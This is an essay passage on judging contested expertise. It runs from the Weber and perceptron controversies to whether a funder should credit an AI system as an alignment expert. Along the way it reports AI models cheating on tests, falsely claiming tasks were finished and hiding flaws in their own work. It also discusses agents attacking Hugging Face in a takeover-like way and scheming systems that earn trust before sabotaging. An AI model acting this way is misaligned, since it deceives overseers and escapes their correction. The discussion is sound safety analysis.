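Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, answers that the calibration pulses were electrical, so Weber could have argued that they were a poor substitute for gravitational waves. He could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test. Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, because it is normally clear that a substitute signal is adequate. Collins denies saying that the critics were irrational. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes the middle position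 that experiments alone may not have settled the question, but that physicists had good reasons to trust some of the experimenters more than others.

The four-hour mistake is especially strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the pulses. The two detectors could not have recorded the same wave four hours apart, so Weber's method had found a signal where there was none. The mistake accidentally tested his method on a case with a known answer, and a novice could have understood the result.

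By 1975, physicists agreed that Joseph Weber had not detected gravitational waves. When he published a detailed defence in 1976, none of them thought it worth answering. The detection of gravitational waves in 2015 did not vindicate him, because more sensitive detectors had never found signals as strong as those he reported. Even so, two physicists who rejected his results wrote in 1978 that none of the later research would have happened without him, so a funder who backed him would have helped start the field even though his discovery was false.

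Alignment researchers face a similar regress when they test models for deception. A good test finds deception where it exists, but researchers may not know whether a particular model is deceptive. They can calibrate the test by training a model to have a hidden aim, as in the auditing experiment described earlier. The theorist can then object, as Weber could have, that a planted aim is a poor substitute for one that arises by itself. So the experimentalist should explain why the two are alike, and also check for false alarms by running the test on models that almost certainly have no hidden aim.

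### The first neural networks

Around 1960 Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify things by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Most other AI researchers wanted to program computers with explicit symbols and rules. In 1969 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved in *Perceptrons* that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections have serious limits, such as difficulty telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

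Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that the field was already in crisis when this book, which is popularly said to have killed it, appeared. Two other leading groups had already given up on neural networks, and the US Defense Department's research agency had chosen to support the symbolic approach. Rosenblatt carried on, but his funding collapsed when Congress required military research money to serve a direct military need. He died in 1971. Papert later made fun of the popular history in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, comparing his part in it to a role in a fairy tale.

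Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only single-layer networks, but many researchers took them as showing that all neural networks were useless. Minsky and Papert also expected networks with more layers to disappoint, but this was an intuition they had not proved. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of such networks was "still mostly unexplored". Neither side had much evidence about these deeper networks, and a novice could have learned this by asking exactly which networks the proofs covered.

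Olazaran, a sociologist, puts great weight on funding and alliances. But the critics also had a technical point, because nobody in 1970 had a good way to train networks with several layers. A commenter on *The perceptron controversy*, an online essay, adds that the hardware would have been unaffordable. Researchers revived the field in the 1980s with back-propagation, an effective training method. The field's greatest success came after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the spectacular results that followed in image recognition and translation.

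### What each cue would have shown

The table scores each disputed claim on five cues: credentials, endorsements, interests, predictions and links to checkable fields. "For" means the cue favoured the claim at the date shown, and "against" means it counted against the claim.

| Disputed claim | Credentials | Endorsements | Interests | Predictions | Links to checkable fields | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
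| Semmelweis, 1849 | Mixed | Mixed | For | For | For | Right on the main point |
| Wegener, 1930 | Against | Mixed | No help | No help | Mixed | Right that continents move |
| Phrenology, 1830 | For | For | Against | No help | Against | Wrong about skulls |
| Weber, 1974 | For | Against | No help | Against | Against | Wrong about his signals |
| Neural networks, 1970 | Mixed | Against | No help | Against | Mixed | Right, but decades later |

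Credentials were misleading in three cases and helpful in none. Endorsements were wrong about phrenology and neural networks, and right about Weber only after other groups had done their own experiments. Looking at who stood to gain helped in two cases. Semmelweis had little to gain from his theory because it blamed doctors, including himself, while Henderson's money was a reason to discount the praise for phrenology.

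Judging experts by their predictions gave the right answer twice and the wrong answer once, for neural networks, whose early results were disappointing. Judging them by their links to checkable fields worked best, with three right answers and no wrong ones. Semmelweis gets a "for" on links partly because of a case in pathology. *Ignaz Semmelweis* reports that a professor died after a student cut him during an autopsy, and that Semmelweis noticed his symptoms were strikingly like those of the mothers with childbed fever.

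Three out of three is weak evidence, though. A cue no better than a coin toss would get all three right one time in eight, and the table tests five cues. Knowing how a dispute ended also makes it easy to find reasons why a cue pointed that way. At the time, the editors of the Paris journal would have marked Semmelweis's predictions as no help.

The time each dispute took to settle is less open to interpretation. Physicists settled Weber's claim in about six years, but Semmelweis's took about thirty, Wegener's more than fifty, and Rosenblatt's case for neural networks more than forty. A funder who drops programmes that show no results after five years will usually save money, but would also have dropped Wegener and Rosenblatt.

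### Why remembered cases mislead

Historians and journalists have much more reason to write about dissenters who turned out to be right than about those who were wrong. This makes it misleading for people who reject a consensus to compare themselves to Semmelweis or Wegener, as they often do.

Suppose 10,000 people have dissented from the experts in their fields and 1 in 100 was right. History records all 100 of these, but only 1 in 20 of the 9,900 who were wrong, which is 495 people. The share of recorded dissenters who were right is then

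100 ÷ (100 + 495) = about 17 percent

Someone who learned about dissent only from history books would think dissenters were right 17 times as often as they are. If history recorded only 1 in 100 mistaken dissenters, the figure would be about 50 percent. An AI adviser might make the same mistake because language models learn from the same written record.

The same selection makes expert agreement look worse than it is. In this example, the experts were right in 99 percent of all the disputes but only 83 percent of the recorded ones. Credentials also look worse than they are, because people rarely write books about unqualified people whom experts correctly ignored. The table's poor results for credentials and endorsements are therefore little reason to disregard either, at least in a field that has a consensus.

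Neither the theorist nor the experimentalist is dissenting from a consensus, so the 1-in-100 figure doesn't apply to them. But if one school's warning about alignment comes true, people will retell it far more often than the warnings that didn't come true, so the funder should ask how many of those there were.

A single case is enough to show that a cue can fail. Phrenology had societies, a journal and a hundred medical supporters and was still wrong, and Weber was a pioneer who was wrong about his own instrument. But five cases chosen for their fame can't show how often such failures happen. To estimate that, researchers could list every disputed claim in one year's issues of a journal, such as a geology journal from 1925, and have people who don't know the outcomes score the cues from documents of the time. The researchers would look up who was right only after the scoring was finished.

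## Deciding whether to credit an AI as an alignment expert

The funder must now decide whether to accept the AI system's offer to judge the two proposals. Suppose the system discusses alignment fluently, does well in exams and has predicted the results of several experiments. Most people would take a human adviser with this record seriously, but there is no accepted rule for AI systems. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that alignment researchers knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do alignment research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

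### Whether an AI should meet a stricter standard

The criteria that work for people often depend on facts about people, which is a reason to hold AI systems to a stricter standard, even though doing so could look like prejudice and might deprive the funder of good advice. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives an unintended example. Claude models have been able to pass the research brainstorming interview used by Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which Jan Leike leads, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025. Leike also lists that model's habit of cheating on programming tests among the worrying signs of the period. More than a year later, agents running the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 still failed both shadow evaluations.

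An interview that tests brainstorming is useful for judging human researchers because few poor ones can brainstorm well. If 90 percent of good researchers pass and 10 percent of poor ones do, a pass raises even odds that a candidate is good to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. AI systems with poor research judgment may pass more often because they were trained on so many research ideas. If 45 percent of them pass, and 90 percent of those with good judgment do, a pass raises even odds only to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

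The funder can therefore require the same probability that a candidate's judgment is good, whether the candidate is a human or an AI system, and still ask the AI system for more evidence. The required probability should rise only when an error would do more damage. An AI system's errors often will, because hundreds of funders might consult the same system and all receive the same bad advice, whereas a poor human adviser usually misleads only a few.

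Asking for more evidence is also more practical with an AI system than with a person, because researchers can repeat the same interview a hundred times without the system remembering it. In the Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI systems, Greenblatt points out that researchers could vary what a system knows and how it reasons, then measure which ways of reasoning work best. They might also reconstruct what a particular way of reasoning would have predicted about past events.

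### Whether an expert must know which school is right

Greenblatt guesses that an AI system would probably deserve credit as an alignment expert if its judgment were comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, even though these four prominent figures in AI safety disagree enormously. The funder might set a higher bar and credit a system only if it can tell whether the theorist or the experimentalist is right.

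A common objection is that disagreement among researchers shows how hard it is to judge these questions well, so people shouldn't hand them to AI systems. Greenblatt replies that a plan relying on human researchers has the same problem. The disagreement counts against AI systems only when they are compared with plans that don't depend on today's researchers, such as enhancing human intelligence. He also expects poorer judgment, within the range found among today's researchers, to make the work less efficient, perhaps five times slower, without ruining it. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements, and AI systems would provide enough labour to pursue several strategies at once.

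The comparison with human researchers is persuasive. A funder who would accept advice from a respected member of either school can't reject an AI system just because it agrees with one of them. The claim about efficiency is weaker because it assumes people can correct mistakes in time. If the theorist is right that current methods will suddenly fail in far more capable systems, an adviser who shares the experimentalist's views might approve a dangerous model. Greenblatt accepts that the overall risk could still be high.

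Four people who disagree can also criticise one another, whereas a thousand copies of a system with Kaplan's judgment, or Soares's, would disagree much less. Greenblatt suggests combining systems that reason in different ways, which would help if they made different mistakes. His argument also leaves open whether any existing system has judgment this good, so the funder would still have to test for it.

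### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's errors

Matching human researchers may not be enough if an AI system's mistakes are harder to find. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think they will be, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives five reasons:

- Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that people miss.
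- AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- AI systems with the same training produce papers with related errors. Ten papers might all seem to show that a new model is safe because they all assume the same theory of how models behave.
- AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between papers become harder to notice.
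- Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

Reviewers could miss more of an AI system's errors than people's, even if the AI system makes fewer. Suppose people write 100 papers, 20 of them seriously flawed, and reviewers catch 75 percent of the flawed ones, so five get through. If an AI system writes 100 papers, 12 of them seriously flawed, and reviewers catch 40 percent of those, about seven get through.

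The five reasons are mostly predictions, and little direct evidence shows how often reviewers miss such errors in alignment research. Bowkis and his colleagues cite developers' own tests on programming tasks. When the tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These results show that models sometimes fake success, but the testers caught them. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, so the first reason describes a difference of degree.

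Reviewers could reduce their risk of overconfidence by giving all AI-generated research less weight, but they would lose some good work. To choose the right discount, they would need to know how many errors they usually miss, which they could estimate by planting errors and counting how many go unnoticed.

A simpler precaution is to ask the AI system what is wrong with its work. According to the magazine Transformer, users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned, though it identified them immediately when asked about them. Greenblatt told the magazine that training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because doing so would lower their scores.

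### Leike's optimism and the replies to it

Leike is more hopeful about automated alignment research. He argues that people only need to build a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, instead of working out on their own how to align a superintelligence. He expects this to be manageable because alignment researchers could still understand the work of a system at their own level.

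His main evidence that models are becoming more trustworthy comes from automated audits. One AI agent places a model in a difficult scenario, such as one where it will soon be shut down unless people come to harm, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then grades the result. By this imperfect measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. By January 2026, Claude was also writing almost all of the research code.

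Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 work on supervising AI systems focused on them. He thinks automated research could still succeed, with models trying many ideas, people filtering the results, and other models replicating the most interesting ones. He also says that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time.

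That is a poor measure of how much taste matters. In the shadow evaluations, a few bad decisions about which hypotheses to drop spoiled both papers. A commenter on Leike's post adds that fuzzy judgments occur throughout research, even in deciding what to plot, so nobody can collect and check them all. The commenter also worries about correlated errors. People could correct some of these while they still review the important results, but only if they can recognise the errors.

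Others question how much good behaviour shows. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become more aligned by several measures, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted by Transformer, thinks that good behaviour in a limited assistant's role tells us very little about more capable systems that work independently.

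Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, gave an example of this problem in an interview with Reed (2026). Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. Irving thinks newer models may generalise better, but he doesn't think people should rely on that generalisation as much as they do.

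Later events are another reason not to be too confident. In July 2026, about six months after Leike's post, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The attack shows that better average audit scores can coexist with a very serious failure, though it doesn't contradict Leike's measurements of Claude, since the agents weren't Anthropic's models. Leike himself warned that even if the problem is solvable, it hasn't been solved yet.

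### When a criterion becomes a training target

For research that is hard to measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, training models to do well on it, and refining it until it is difficult to exploit. This might produce useful automated researchers, but it would make the rubric less useful to the funder as a test of expertise.

Suppose 90 percent of AI systems with good judgment and 10 percent of those without it would score well on a new rubric. A high score then multiplies the odds that a system has good judgment by 9. If developers train their systems on the rubric and 60 percent of those without good judgment learn to score well, a high score multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A funder who started at even odds would then be 60 percent confident that a high-scoring system has good judgment, instead of 90 percent.

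Refining the rubric closes only the loopholes that people have noticed, and further training may lead a model to find the others. Christiano warns that models trained to get high scores sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

Training for a test can also teach the skill the test is meant to measure, as it often does for students. In the study of automated alignment researchers, methods developed on several benchmarks carried over to one the agents never saw. A fresh test can therefore help distinguish real improvement from practice. If a system gains 30 points on a published test, most of that gain is probably real if it also gains 25 on a hidden test, but probably not if it gains only 3.

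Even a hidden test becomes a less reliable measure when people use it to choose the winner. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full paper on that study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked the method to examine further by its score on the unseen benchmark, so that score was no longer a clean measure of the chosen method. For the final check, they used simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice. The funder should ask developers which tests they used in training, which they used to choose between versions, and which they used for neither.

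Conceptual work poses a further difficulty because someone still has to mark a hidden test. Greenblatt warns that a system trained on human judgments of such work may learn to imitate them, including their mistakes. He suggests using weaker reviewers' judgments to choose training methods, then having better reviewers assess the results. If the scores fall by more than random error would explain, the methods worked partly by exploiting the weaker reviewers' mistakes. The funder could try this on topics where one group of reviewers clearly knows more than another, but not on a question that divides the best researchers.

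### Combining several cues

No single cue is strong enough to establish expertise, so the funder has to combine them. Suppose the funder initially gives the AI system a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) of having good judgment about alignment. The system then passes three tests, each of which a system with good judgment is three times as likely to pass as one without it.

| How the three cues are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of expertise | Probability |
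|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Partly overlapping | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| All repeat one underlying fact | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The last row could describe a system that passes an imitation game, predicts how a panel will rate proposals and writes an essay that reviewers admire. It could do all three just by knowing from its reading what alignment researchers approve of. The funder would learn more if the system found planted errors in unpublished arguments, predicted the results of unpublished experiments and made good progress in another field starting from what that field knew at an earlier time. Knowing researchers' opinions would help much less with these tasks.

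The funder can check for overlap by giving the tests to systems that are unlikely to be experts, such as old models or models told to imitate one school. Suppose 30 percent of these systems pass the second test, but 90 percent of those that passed the first test do. If 90 percent of experts also pass the second test, it provides no further evidence of expertise for a system that has already passed the first.

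Failures often matter more than passes. If 90 percent of experts and 30 percent of others pass a test, a pass favours expertise by 3 to 1, but a failure counts against it by 7 to 1. If three independent passes had raised the probability that a system is an expert to 75 percent, one independent failure would lower it to 30 percent. A developer who reports only the passes can make a system look much better than it is, so the funder should choose the tests in advance and count every result.

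The starting odds are a judgment too. From even odds, the three passes would raise the probability to 96 percent if they were independent and 75 percent if they all repeated one fact. The funder should publish the likelihood ratios as well as the conclusion, so that people who started with different odds can reach their own conclusions.

### Crediting one task at a time

An AI system can deserve credit as an expert in some parts of alignment research but not others. Greenblatt describes a form of partial deference in which people rely fully on AI systems for some tasks and keep control of the rest. He expects this to become important well before anyone defers to AI systems on everything.

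The funder can set a separate bar for each task by considering the cost of an error. Let G be what the funder gains by relying on the system if its judgment is good, and L what the funder loses if it isn't, both compared with the best alternative. Relying on the system is worthwhile if the probability that its judgment is good is higher than

L ÷ (G + L)

The bar is 50 percent if the possible gain and loss are equal, 90 percent if the loss would be nine times the gain, and 99 percent if the loss would be 99 times the gain.

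For each task, the funder should require several cues of expertise that are likely to fail in different ways. It should also write down in advance what would end the arrangement, because otherwise it would be easy to excuse each failure after it happened. The funder should reassess each new version of the model before crediting it with the same expertise.

| Task | Cost of a missed error | Reasonable credit now | Grounds for withdrawing it |
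|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments with a clear score | Usually low | Yes, with independent scoring | Reruns that fail, or cheating above an agreed rate |
| Reviewing papers | Moderate | For flaws that people can confirm, but not for approval | Too many missed errors or false alarms on test papers |
| Choosing research directions | A grant and several years | One opinion among several | Advice that changes when only the wording does |
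| Judging whether a new model is safe | Possibly irreversible | None as the final judge | Not applicable |

The evidence of AI skill in alignment research is strongest for running experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a test on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from a weaker one. Two researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, Claude agents recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that automating this kind of research is already practical.

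Chen and colleagues also had agents work for a week on each of two much larger models, and the agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. In both studies, people supplied a clear measure of success, and a separate program or model could score the results. Errors in such work mostly waste computing time, as long as someone reruns the important experiments before relying on them.

How far to trust an AI's review of a paper depends on the verdict, because people can check a claimed flaw far more easily than a claim that the paper has none. The AI review tool in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance, so there is no evidence that it could recognise a good paper. The funder could use such a tool to look for flaws and give its approval little weight until the tool has done well on a mix of sound papers and papers with planted errors.

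Choosing research directions is harder still. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists steering a body of research as one of the important fuzzy tasks that people supervise badly. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study didn't need researchers' ideas to start from, but they had a score to guide them. Their scores kept rising even though the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Agents can therefore succeed at raising a score without the wide exploration that a preparadigmatic field may need.

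The AI system should therefore not make the final choice between the theorist and the experimentalist. If a bad grant would do about as much harm as a good one would do good, the threshold for crediting it is 50 percent, and three partly overlapping cues bring the system only to 43 percent. The funder could still ask the system for the best objections to each proposal and treat its preference as one opinion among several. By Greenblatt's argument, the system would need to show research judgment as good as a respected researcher's to earn a larger role, but would not need to be right about the whole dispute.

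An AI must meet by far the highest standard when judging whether a new model is safe, because a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible, according to Irving's interview with Reed. If a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a safe model would do good, an AI judge would need a 99 percent chance of being right, and no existing combination of tests comes close to showing that. AI systems can still collect evidence and look for reasons why a model might be unsafe.

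Human experts probably couldn't meet a 99 percent standard either. If developers can wait, they should delay the model until someone has better evidence. If they can't or won't, they should consider whether the AI system would judge better than the people who would otherwise decide. Greenblatt warns that as time runs out, relying on an AI system could become the best remaining option and still be extremely risky.

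### Competence and intent

An AI system that does excellent research may still have aims that its users would reject. Greenblatt mostly sets scheming aside, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* does the same with deliberate sabotage. Their arguments about how much judgment is enough and how people might miss mistakes therefore apply to systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

A system that wanted to gain people's trust before misusing it would have good reason to do well on tests of competence. If it would pass them as often as an honest system of equal ability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing gives no evidence about its aims. A funder who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the system had hidden aims should still think so after its work receives 100 excellent reviews. But the reviews would make the funder more willing to give the system important work, where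 sabotage could do more harm.

Evidence about intent has to come from other sources, such as audits by people with access to the system's internal workings and training data. Until those methods are reliable, the funder should give an AI system only tasks where people could detect sabotage and undo the damage, however good its work has been.
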